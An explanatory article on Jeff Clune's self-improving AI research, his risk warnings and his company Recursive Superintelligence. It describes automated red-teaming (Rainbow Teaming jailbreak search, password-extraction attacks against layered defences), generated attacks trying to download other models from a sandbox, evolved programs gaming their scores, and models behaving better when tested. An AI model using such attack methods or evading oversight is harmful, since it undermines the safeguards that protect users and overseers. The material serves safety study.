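# Jeff Clune's work on self-improving AI and warnings about its risks

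## What Clune builds and what Clune has warned about

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who works on algorithms that design better artificial intelligence (AI). Clune has warned since at least 2019 that this kind of research is dangerous, and the paper that set out the research programme has a section on how it might go badly wrong. In January 2026 Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that builds self-improving AI, which changes its own code or training to perform better.

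According to the curriculum vitae on his website, Clune earned two degrees in philosophy before completing a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State University in 2010. He taught at the University of Wyoming from 2013 to 2019 and helped to lead Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that became Uber AI Labs after Uber bought it. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, joined the University of British Columbia in 2021 and took a post at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, in 2022. He advised Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025 and LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, from 2025 to 2026.

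### Open-endedness and AI-generating algorithms

In machine learning, a researcher usually picks a goal, such as maximising the share of photographs that a neural network labels correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the network until that share stops rising. An open-ended process, such as evolution or science, keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. Clune wants software to be open-ended because pursuing a very ambitious goal directly is a poor way to reach it. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives the example of the microwave oven, which grew out of radar. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster each year would not have produced it. Clune borrows another example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two frequent co-authors, who point out that nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores, because no bacterium would score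 higher than another.

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is an algorithm that learns how to produce general AI, by which Clune means AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. Clune contrasts this with the "manual path", on which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and later work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them. Clune thinks both paths are worth pursuing but backs the automatic one for two reasons. First, people spent years designing the visual features that computers used to recognise objects, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. Second, Darwinian evolution, a mindless algorithm, has already produced general intelligence once. Neither reason is conclusive. The history concerns parts of AI systems, so applying it to whole systems is an extrapolation, and evolution used a vast amount of computation, running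 across a planet for billions of years. Clune acknowledges the point about computation and professes "high uncertainty" about which path will win.

The proposal has three pillars. The first is automatically searching for neural network architectures, which are plans for how the networks are wired. The second is meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains a network to learn new tasks better. The third is automatically generating training environments, so that the algorithm makes up its own problems and puts them in a useful order. Clune thought the third was the least studied and probably the hardest.

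POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an early attempt that Clune and colleagues published in 2019, pairs obstacle courses with simulated robots that learn to cross them. Once a robot does well enough, POET copies its course with a small change, such as a wider gap. It tries the existing robots on the new course and keeps the course if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. A copy of the best robot then continues learning there. Sometimes POET replaces a robot that has stopped improving with one from another course, which then does much better. But POET could vary only hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never produce a door or a game of chess. Checking a problem's difficulty also doesn't show whether the problem is worthwhile or dull.

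### Choosing what is worth learning

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, addresses the risk that a learner will spend forever on dull tasks, such as rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns, because it keeps improving a little each time. Clune is the last-named author.

Researchers had tried for years to write a formula for what people find interesting, for instance by rewarding a learner for behaving differently from before. Such formulas run into Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A formula for novelty matches human interest in the cases its designer had in mind, but an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. The easiest high scores to find often come from cases where the formula no longer matches human interest, such as thousands of behaviours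 that are technically different but uninteresting.

OMNI replaces the formula with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a large language model. People write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing can imitate the judgement. In its basic version the method works like this:

1. Test the learner on each task at intervals and keep two running averages of its success rate: a fast one, *p*, and a slow one, *q*, which comes from averaging *p* again.
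2. Compute learning progress as |*w*(*p*) − *w*(*q*)|, where *w* is a function that stretches differences between low success rates. A large value means that the learner is either improving at the task or forgetting it, and both are reasons to practise.
3. Give the foundation model a list of what the learner already does well, along with some worked examples, and have it label the other tasks interesting or boring.
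4. Multiply the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001, rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and draw the next training tasks from the result.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 dull ones (collecting wood, then collecting two pieces of wood, and so on) and 1,023 impossible ones. A learner that drew tasks at random reached a success rate of at least 20% on 3 of the 15. Learning progress alone raised that to 9, and OMNI raised it to 14, about as good as an oracle that knew the right labels. This is a fairly easy test of taste, since the researchers decided what counted as dull and most people would agree with them. A second experiment, in a simulated kitchen, was more demanding because GPT-4 had to invent the tasks itself and write code to check them. The learner mastered 13 tasks,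 compared with 2 using learning progress over random tasks and none using random tasks alone.

Zhang and colleagues thought Goodhart's law still applied to their method. They expected any model of interest to go wrong once an algorithm optimises against it, and proposed correcting it with new human ratings as often as necessary. They mention AI safety in only half a sentence, at the start of the paper, where they say the gains from more powerful AI depend on solving "the real, significant challenges of AI safety and existential risk".

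OMNI still set its tasks inside worlds that people had built. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had the foundation model write the worlds as well; EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, both solved and failed. A language model reads a handful of similar entries and proposes a new task in plain English. A further prompt turns the proposal into Python code that defines how the world starts, how it changes from moment to moment, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. If the code does not run, the model gets the error message and up to five tries to fix it. The system also compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing. A learner then trains on the task, starting from the skills of a learner that solved a similar one, and separate generated code checks whether it has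 succeeded.

The tasks follow the learners' abilities. After one learner failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks had no boxes. The automatic success check was less reliable. It matched human verdicts only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 people, so the archive probably records a fair number of tasks wrongly.

The move to code matters because Python can express any computation. In 2019, Clune called a generator that can create every possible learning environment "Darwin Complete". OMNI-EPIC falls short because it writes for a single physics simulator, and Faldor and colleagues suggest letting a later version download, modify or write simulators. They don't address how to contain such a system when they discuss that step. Safety appears in one clause of the introduction, where they promise great benefits "provided we can address the critical safety and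 existential risks involved", including those specific to open-ended algorithms.

### Agents that write agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, applied the recipe to the solver instead of the task. An agent is a foundation model plus the code and tools that let it act over many steps. The code might make the model reason in writing before it answers, have several copies debate, or send a draft back for criticism. Researchers had mostly written such code by hand. Hu and colleagues gave the job to a "meta agent", a foundation model instructed to invent interesting new agents, and named the procedure Meta Agent Search. They called the wider research area ADAS, after the paper's title.

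The search starts from an archive of known designs. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words and writes it as a single Python function, using a framework of under 100 lines that handles routine work. It reviews its draft twice for novelty. The new agent then attempts a set of validation questions, and the meta agent gets up to five chances to fix errors. The agent is then added to the archive with its score. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, a 2025 paper that takes ADAS as its main reference, summarizes the loop in symbols. The program selects a context from the archive *A*, draws an agent *f* from the meta agent given that context, computes its score *s*, and adds the pair (*f*, *s*) to *A*.

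Keeping the weaker designs mattered because the best agent for ARC, a set of visual puzzles, combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 of the search that had not scored well when they first appeared. On mathematics problems in several languages, the best discovered agent solved 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best human design. This was the main result, though it is now of historical interest because the agents ran on GPT-3.5. On graduate-level science questions, the best discovered agent led by three points, which was within the error bars.

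The meta agent stays fixed, so ADAS automates design but is not fully self-improving. Hu and colleagues suggested that future work could use the same method to improve the meta agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own code, went in that direction.

ADAS devotes three paragraphs to safety, more than either OMNI paper. Hu and colleagues thought deliberate harm was very unlikely from the models they used, but accepted that generated code could still be destructive by mistake. They ran all of it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach or change, inspected it by hand and put warnings in the published code. Manual inspection is practical for a search of 30 rounds but would be hard to keep up over thousands. They briefly addressed the larger worry that ADAS might hasten general AI, but placed that debate outside the paper's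 scope. They judged publication beneficial on balance, partly because it shows that such a system needs only paid access to a foundation model and no costly hardware. That ease is also a reason against publishing, since the paper gives readers the method along with the warning.

### The warnings in order of date

Clune's warnings grew out of an older observation that evolving programs often do things nobody asked for. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues put out a call for such stories and chose 32, from the work of more than 50 researchers. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020. Digital evolution copies programs, varies them at random and, in most engineering uses, breeds from the ones with the highest fitness score. In one group of anecdotes, the score differed from what the researcher wanted, and evolution maximised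 the score. The introduction conveys more delight than alarm. A call for surprising stories can't show how often surprises happen, but the collection makes it hard to blame the failure on one laboratory's carelessness.

In the 2019 essay, the same observation became part of a warning. Clune spent about ten paragraphs on safety and ethics, and the largest concern was that an AI-GA is, by definition, an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence superior to our own. More computation will not suddenly turn a Go-playing program into something else, but an AI-GA project might do little of interest for years until somebody combined the right ingredients with enough computing power, and that person might find out only afterwards. "That makes AI-GA research more dangerous," Clune concluded, while adding that this was unlikely to happen soon and that signs of progress would probably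 come first.

Clune's next concern was the values such a system would end up with. Someone who sets up conditions and waits for intelligence to emerge has less control over the result than someone who builds a machine piece by piece, and the conditions that work fastest could produce the worst values. Ruthless competition in a simulated world might produce violence and deception along with intelligence, and some groups would have a reason to use it anyway. The resulting system would probably be harder to understand too, although Clune conceded that ordinary networks may become so opaque that the difference stops mattering. Clune also asked whether simulated creatures might suffer in the process, as animals did during evolution.

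Clune published anyway. He reasoned that technology had on balance done more good than harm, though this one might be an exception, that society could prepare better for a danger it knew about, and that somebody would take this path if it was the fastest one to general AI. The essay gives no probability of catastrophe from AI. Its 1% figure comes from an analogy in which people learn of a 1% chance that an asteroid will end civilisation and would be foolish not to start planning.

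Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the creativity people want from an open-ended search may be what makes it hard to control. They distinguished three things: the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter hopes for, such as a beneficial general AI; the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm rewards; and the agent incentives, which are whatever the resulting agents come to pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the first two are nearly the same, since a researcher who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the experimenter rewards something else, such as survival or novelty, and hopes that the search will also produce what they want. The designer therefore influences the result indirectly, as a regulator influences an economy.

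Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their example. It rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who have sexual desires and use birth control. They regard this drift from what was rewarded as a good thing, since love, justice and curiosity for its own sake would look like waste to a strict maximiser of offspring. Yet much research on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and value, tries to prevent such drift. Experimenters who keep agents strictly to their incentives may lose what made the search worth running, but if they allow drift, they have to accept whatever values emerge.

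In 2020 nobody had the facts needed to judge how bad the trade-off is. Ecoffet and colleagues cited foxes that breeders tamed in 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. They also cited the cane toads that people released in Australia to solve one problem, and which caused havoc without solving it. They proposed stopping an open-ended run partway, restarting it many times with different random seeds and measuring how far the copies diverge. They also proposed a benchmark that would reward a search for filling certain niches without ever producing a good solution in forbidden ones. They ran no experiments and offered "few confident recommendations". Their argument applies directly to Clune's later system OMNI-EPIC, which has no final objective. It fits ADAS less well, because ADAS scores every agent on a benchmark and so is closer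 to ordinary machine learning, where a badly chosen score is a familiar danger.

By 2023 journalists were asking Clune about AI catastrophe. Clune's website has a *Press Coverage* list of articles that cover the laboratory's research or include its commentary. The 2023 entries include "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" from *The New Yorker* and "'I hope I'm wrong': Why some experts see doom in AI" from *The Globe and Mail*. The 2021 entries include an *MIT Technology Review* article titled "AI is learning how to create itself". These headlines are weak evidence that Clune's views shifted, since the press as a whole took up AI risk after the release of ChatGPT.

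Clune's most prominent warning is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which he wrote with 24 co-authors and which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper warns that AI systems able to outperform people in many critical fields might arrive within the current decade or the next, and that people could irreversibly lose control of them, with human extinction among the possible outcomes. This is the closest thing to a timeline with Clune's name on it, and the paper presents it as a possibility to take seriously, without giving odds.

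Their requests were specific. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Companies should also commit in advance to particular safety measures if their systems show particular dangerous abilities. Governments should:

- protect whistleblowers and require reports of incidents;
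- give outside auditors deep access to the most advanced systems from the start of development;
- make developers prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers must;
- hold developers liable for harms that they could have foreseen and prevented;
- prepare to license the most capable systems, and to halt their development if necessary.

Bengio and colleagues wanted the closest scrutiny for the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and light rules for small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. ADAS, which appeared three months later, is hard to place in either group. It came from a university laboratory and needed no supercomputer, but it made existing models more capable by wrapping them in better code. Bengio and colleagues had partly foreseen this problem in *Science*, where they warned that a system that passes a test for dangerous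 abilities may show them later, after enhancements of this sort.

Clune has consistently held that AI-GA research is more dangerous than the manual path, a claim already in print in 2019, four years before OMNI. But Clune later addressed a different audience and asked more of it. In 2019 Clune urged AI-GA researchers to do safety work themselves and to stay in constant contact with safety specialists; by 2024 Clune was asking governments to be ready to stop companies. Clune also continued to believe that somebody would build such systems anyway. In 2019 Clune wrote that society was unlikely to pass up the fastest path to general AI, and five years later Hu and colleagues wrote that the continued development of self-improving AI "appears inevitable".

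## Clune's reasons for continuing

### The company and the essay

Recursive Superintelligence came out of stealth on 13 May 2026 with $650 million from investors, who valued it at $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 employees, with offices in London and San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. GV, Google's venture capital arm, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, is the chief executive. GV's own account of the deal, *Recursive Superintelligence*, lists the other seven founders as Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian, Tim Shi and Clune.

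The company wants to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In its launch statement, it said the fastest way there was AI that uses open-ended algorithms to improve itself recursively, with each improvement helping to make the next. It plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later. GV describes the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs".

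The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that Recursive had published no technical results at launch. In July Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement to supply the company with computing. By then Recursive's automated research system had set records on three benchmarks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Many people asked Clune how his work on self-improving AI fitted with his years of warnings about it. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He also acknowledges "tremendous risks", describes many nights of lost sleep, and tells readers who worry about self-improving AI that "I am one of you".

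### Benefits that outweigh the risks

Clune's first reason is that superintelligence would probably do more good than harm. Clune begins with present suffering: children dying of leukaemia, parents declining into Alzheimer's disease, people without clean water or schooling, and species dying out because nobody knows how to give people what they want without destroying ecosystems. Clune argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases, and that it should create abundance without further damaging the planet and give everyone a nearly free personal education. Clune expects "massive disruption" along the way and thinks societies will have to rethink how they share resources so that the worst-off benefit.

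The argument is strong because it includes the deaths that could result from not building superintelligence as well as those that could result from building it. If superintelligence would cure leukaemia, then children it would have saved will die if it isn't built, and nobody can call the decision not to build it the safe one without counting those deaths.

How much risk this justifies depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits, which Clune does not say. He also gives no probability of catastrophe. Suppose that building superintelligence leads to catastrophe with probability *p*, and write *B* for the value of a good outcome and *L* for the loss in a catastrophe, both measured against never building it. Building is then worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). This limit on *p* is 50% if the loss would be as large as the benefit,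 and 1% if it would be 99 times as large, perhaps because extinction also removes every future generation. The wording of the conclusion also varies, from benefits that "outweigh the risks" near the start to benefits that are "more likely to" do so at the end.

Clune also leaves open how much of the benefit depends on self-improvement. Superintelligence would bring the cures and the abundance however people built it. Recursive says self-improvement is the fastest route. But if a slower route would also get there, taking the extra risk of the fast one would only bring the benefits sooner. That would matter a great deal to people who are dying now, but it is a smaller benefit than the one Clune describes.

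### If somebody will build it anyway

Clune believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, a view he already leaned towards in 2019. He concludes that the best thing he can do is work on making it as safe, aligned and beneficial as possible. If he is right that it is inevitable, worried researchers who refuse to take part do not prevent the danger, and they leave the work to people who may worry less. Clune respects those who stay away, but wants people who care about safety to be involved.

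If self-improving AI is coming whatever Clune does, then its cures and dangers are coming too, and his choice can affect only how soon it arrives and how likely a bad outcome is. The conclusion that he should continue therefore follows only if careful people reduce the danger by more than their skill and money increase it by speeding up the technology's arrival. Clune does not state this premise or argue for it.

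The essay offers no evidence of inevitability either, but other companies' work in 2026 provides some. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had developed a method that made text generation more than 20% faster, and that Google DeepMind had built AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for new algorithms. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a November report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with writing code accounted for 80% of the speed-up. METR stressed the uncertainty, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

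AI is already speeding up AI research at companies that Clune does not work for. That supports a loose version of the premise, in which researchers use AI to build better AI. Recursive is pursuing a stricter version, a loop that runs without human intervention. The Next Web noted that no major laboratory had organised its whole business around such a loop. Such a loop may still be inevitable, but the evidence for that is weaker.

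In the essay, Clune cites the *Science* paper's call for governments to be ready to halt development, but he names no experimental result, dangerous ability or failed test that would lead his own company, Recursive, to pause.

### Using open-ended search to make AI safer

Clune's third reason is that open-ended algorithms and recursive self-improvement can make AI development safer. The surprises that make an open-ended search hard to control also help it find faults, because human testers mostly check for problems they can imagine. He cites three methods from his own and his colleagues' earlier work, which he says find surprising abilities and failures in leading models and so can help people understand the weaknesses and "automatically patch them".

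The papers support the claim about finding faults much better than the claim about patching them. They tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the scores are out of date. They also tested finished models, not systems that were changing themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which the essay does not cite, includes a small experiment closer to that case.

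*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automates red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Rocktäschel is a co-author and Clune is not, but the method builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best one overall, so it would keep the fastest ant even though a cheetah is faster.

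In Rainbow Teaming, the archive is a grid of prompts, with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell, favouring cells where the attacks are still weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's harm and then its style, and the program discards rewrites that are too close to the original. The target model answers the new prompt. Another model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe answer.

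After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe and agreed with human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The archive helped, since a version that wrote each prompt from scratch did worse.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried to make Llama 2 more resistant to the attacks. They ran the search against it 15 times, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs and tested it on prompts from the other three. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But those test prompts came from searches against the original model. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive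 worked. The 39% figure is the better guide to safety, because a real attacker would also keep searching. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of attack and training to lower that rate, but did not run them.

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) wanted to find out what a model can do without deciding beforehand what to test. One foundation model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which may be a copy of itself. Much as in OMNI-EPIC, the scientist reads some earlier tasks, writes new ones in Python with a way of scoring the answers, and discards those that add nothing to the archive. It also adjusts the difficulty to the subject, which then attempts each task several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a fault.

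With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple edits to a sentence. It reversed the words and changed the capitals but did not replace "dog" with "cat". About a fifth of its proposals still counted as new at the end. With the same subject, Claude Sonnet 3.5 as scientist produced 2,873 tasks, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. The tasks the method finds therefore depend a good deal on which model acts as scientist.

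People who checked the GPT-4o tasks judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.86 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). But the automatic judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed least with people on very difficult tasks. This weakness matters for safety testing because a dangerous new ability is likely to show up on hard tasks first.

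Lu and colleagues did not repair any of the faults, but they suggested that developers could use the results to fix a model before release. They recommended using the method alongside existing safety tests. They also pointed out that models could improve themselves by training on the tasks, so the same archive could help make models safer or speed up progress.

Self-play trains programs by having them compete against opponents that improve along with them. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had foundation models write the code for both sides. The variant that did best overall keeps an archive of strategies for each side. If a new strategy is different enough from the others, it is added. Otherwise, the archive keeps the better of the new strategy and its nearest neighbour. In a simulated game of tag between a fast car that turns badly and a slower, nimbler runner,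 this variant produced players about as good as strong human designs.

The safety experiment used Gandalf, a game in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. An attack is a message to the model and code that works out the password from the reply. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the attacks, and GPT-4o-mini guarded the password behind seven levels of human-designed defence. The table gives the median success rate for the best variant over four runs.

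| Level | Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% |
| 2 | An instruction to keep the password secret | 100% |
| 3 | A filter that blocks replies containing the password | 70% |
| 4 | A second model that checks replies | 70% |
| 5 | A filter that blocks requests with the words "password" or "secret" | 100% |
| 6 | A second model that checks requests | 90% |
| 7 | All the checks from levels 3 to 6 together | 0% |

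The search was needed here, because the same model never got past levels 5 to 7 when it wrote attacks without feedback on how earlier ones had done.

Dharna and colleagues then had the system write new defences. They tested these against 18 of the strongest attacks, three for each beaten level, and rejected any defence that refused harmless questions. Within ten rounds, none of the 18 attacks could get the password. Dharna and colleagues inferred that automated self-play would probably close such holes as soon as it found them. That goes well beyond the test, in which the attacks could not adapt to the new defences. Stopping these attacks was not very hard, since level 7 already stopped every attack and the version without feedback also learned to stop all 18. Open-ended search made a clear difference to the attacks but little or none to the defences. The new defences added instructions and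 checks around the model but did not change the model itself.

Some of the generated attacks tried to download other AI models to help them. The attempts failed because the sandbox had no internet access. Dharna and colleagues took this as evidence that the sandbox was sufficient, though none of the attacks they described tried to break out of it. They acknowledged that somebody could use the method to find weaknesses and keep them secret, but argued that telling other researchers was safer than pretending the possibility did not exist.

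### What Recursive has promised

Clune writes that Recursive will keep developing methods like these three as its AI becomes more powerful. He adds that the company will prioritise safety and alignment and "scale those efforts as needed". He does not name a specific safeguard, such as an outside body with the power to carry out checks, or a test that a system must pass before it may change its own code.

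Other descriptions of the company are just as general. GV credits the founders with a "commitment to safety", the World Economic Forum's short company profile, *Recursive Superintelligence*, gives the aim as "safe, recursive self-improvement", and Amazon's announcement describes AI that runs experiments on "how to safely improve itself". A search in December 2026 found no safety policy, staff or research that Recursive had made public.

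## The case against continuing

### Critics of Clune and critics of the field

Few people have criticised Clune's work on self-improving AI by name. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, come closest. They call autonomous self-improvement a "misguided" goal and contrast their proposal with other work, including Clune's 2019 essay and the AI Scientist, a 2024 system by Clune and colleagues that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Foerster co-wrote the AI Scientist paper with Clune.

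Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that all open-ended AI carries special risks, and they cite Clune's essay, POET and the AI Scientist as examples of such AI. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, which covers a paper by evolutionary biologists, names the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards self-improvement. flyingpenguin's *Darwin AI Ward*, a polemical blog post, complains that the machine "judges its own success". That is wrong about the main score, which comes from coding benchmarks that people wrote.

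This body of criticism is small. A search in December 2026 found nobody who had criticised Recursive by name on safety grounds. It also found no reply from Clune to any of these writers, so his side of each dispute has to come from his essay, his papers and an interview.

Most of the criticism concerns self-improving AI in general, and some of it comes from people close to Clune. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. David Krueger also co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article with Clune. Clune himself co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with 21 others, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI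 and Anthropic. Clune and the critics agree that the danger is real but disagree about what to do about it.

### Whether safety has to come first

Sheth and colleagues start from a two-part definition of open-endedness. In it, an observer watches a system until time *t* and then tries to predict what it will produce at a later time *u*. The quantity ℓ(*t*, *u*) is how wrong the observer expects to be.

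- The system is novel if, for every *t* < *u*, there is a still later time *v* with ℓ(*t*, *v*) > ℓ(*t*, *u*). Some future output is always harder to predict.
- It is learnable if ℓ(*u*, *v*) < ℓ(*t*, *v*) whenever *t* < *u* < *v*. Watching for longer makes the same output easier to predict.

Random noise fails the second condition. A system that meets both is unpredictable by definition, so nobody can check its future outputs in advance. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries and one day produces the recipe for a dangerous virus.

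This shows less than it may seem to, because safety depends on whether some limit holds for every output, including the surprising ones. For example, everyone knows that a strong chess program's next move will be legal, even though nobody can predict the move.

Their other two reasons explain why such limits may fail. Alignment can drift because the system's skills and goals change as it runs, so a test it passed one month may not apply the next. Parts that are harmless separately can also behave badly together. Control weakens because the initial instructions go out of date and the outputs become too complex for people to judge. The cause of a failure is also hard to find, since a second run from the same starting point may develop differently.

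Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that humans who control the breeding of AI systems can test only what a complex system does, and that such tests easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 runs, for example, 1,000 test runs will show no failure about 90% of the time. The same problem applies to any archive whose members are chosen by benchmark score.

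Sheth and colleagues propose several remedies:

- cheap monitors that check every output and pass doubtful cases to stronger models or to people;
- limits on how far a new output may depart from known ones, and on how complex it may be;
- alignment training and safety tests that continue while the system changes;
- compulsory audits of sufficiently capable systems.

They did not test any of these. They accept that safety may slow progress, and they claim that no system can have speed, novelty and safety at once. They illustrate this claim with a triangle but do not prove it. They also recommend using open-ended search to attack and test other models, with Rainbow Teaming as an example, so they share part of Clune's third reason for continuing.

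The revised version, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. The earlier title called safety essential, while the new one puts it before deployment. The abstract now mentions agents that evolve themselves, says existing safety frameworks alone are unlikely to be enough, and asks researchers to deal with the risks "before large-scale deployment". *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from one author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, is milder, saying that safety research "must advance alongside capabilities".

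The Darwin Gödel Machine paper cites the 2025 version, so Clune's group knew of the argument. Clune does not answer it directly in his essay. His promise to scale safety efforts "as needed" is consistent with the milder wording but not with the new title. Neither version includes a call for researchers to stop. But "deployment" is an awkward threshold for self-improving AI, because a system that rewrites itself inside a company could become dangerous before any customer uses it.

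### What inevitability leaves open

If self-improving AI is coming anyway, the case for taking part depends on whether safety work reduces the risk by more than faster progress increases it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without Clune's company self-improving AI would arrive in ten years with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The company's safety work lowers that chance by three percentage points, but its research also makes the technology arrive sooner, and each lost year of preparation adds two points. The company would then increase the overall risk if it brought the date forward by more than a year and a half.

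| Clune's choice | Years until arrival | Added by lost time | Removed by safety work | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Joins, and progress gains one year | 9 | 2 points | 3 points | 19% |
| Joins, and progress gains two years | 8 | 4 points | 3 points | 21% |

Self-improving AI arrives in every row of the table, but joining makes the world safer in one case and more dangerous in another. The break-even point is a year and a half.

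Somebody might accept the extra percentage point of risk in the last row because the cures would come two years sooner. Let *b* be the value of one year of those benefits and *D* the difference in value between a good outcome and a catastrophe. Joining is then better on average if 0.79 × 2*b* > 0.01*D*, or if *D* is less than 158 years of benefits. Someone who counts only people now alive might accept that, but almost certainly not someone who also counts all future generations.

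Nobody knows the real numbers. In Clune's favour, Recursive is small and much larger companies are already doing similar work, so it may not bring the date forward by much. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Anthropic's Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. OpenAI has built an automated "research intern" and wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on xAI's models. The Japanese company Sakana AI has opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

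The same facts limit how much good Recursive can do. If another company builds self-improving AI first, Recursive's safety work will help only if that company adopts it. Clune's habit of publishing makes adoption more likely, but it also spreads his methods for self-improvement.

Some leading AI companies don't treat recursive self-improvement as a settled outcome. The technology site Stuff quotes Anthropic as writing that it "is not inevitable", although it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ABC News reported the same month that several AI leaders had joined a call to slow down, and that OpenAI thought whether to proceed should depend on human control and "informed democratic choices".

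A call to slow down is not an agreement to do so, and both Anthropic and OpenAI continue to automate their own research. But such calls weaken the argument from inevitability, because they imply that companies can choose the pace. A few laboratories will find it harder to agree on a slower pace if a well-funded newcomer might ignore it. Clune does not say in his essay whether Recursive would join a slowdown.

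### Whether automated research will make AI safer

Clune hopes that self-improving AI will also help with safety. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automation to help capability research much more than alignment research. An automated researcher needs a score to judge whether an idea worked, and capability research has plenty of these. On one benchmark of software repairs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment research mostly lacks such scores, because nobody has a good measure of whether a system is honest or would let people correct it. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

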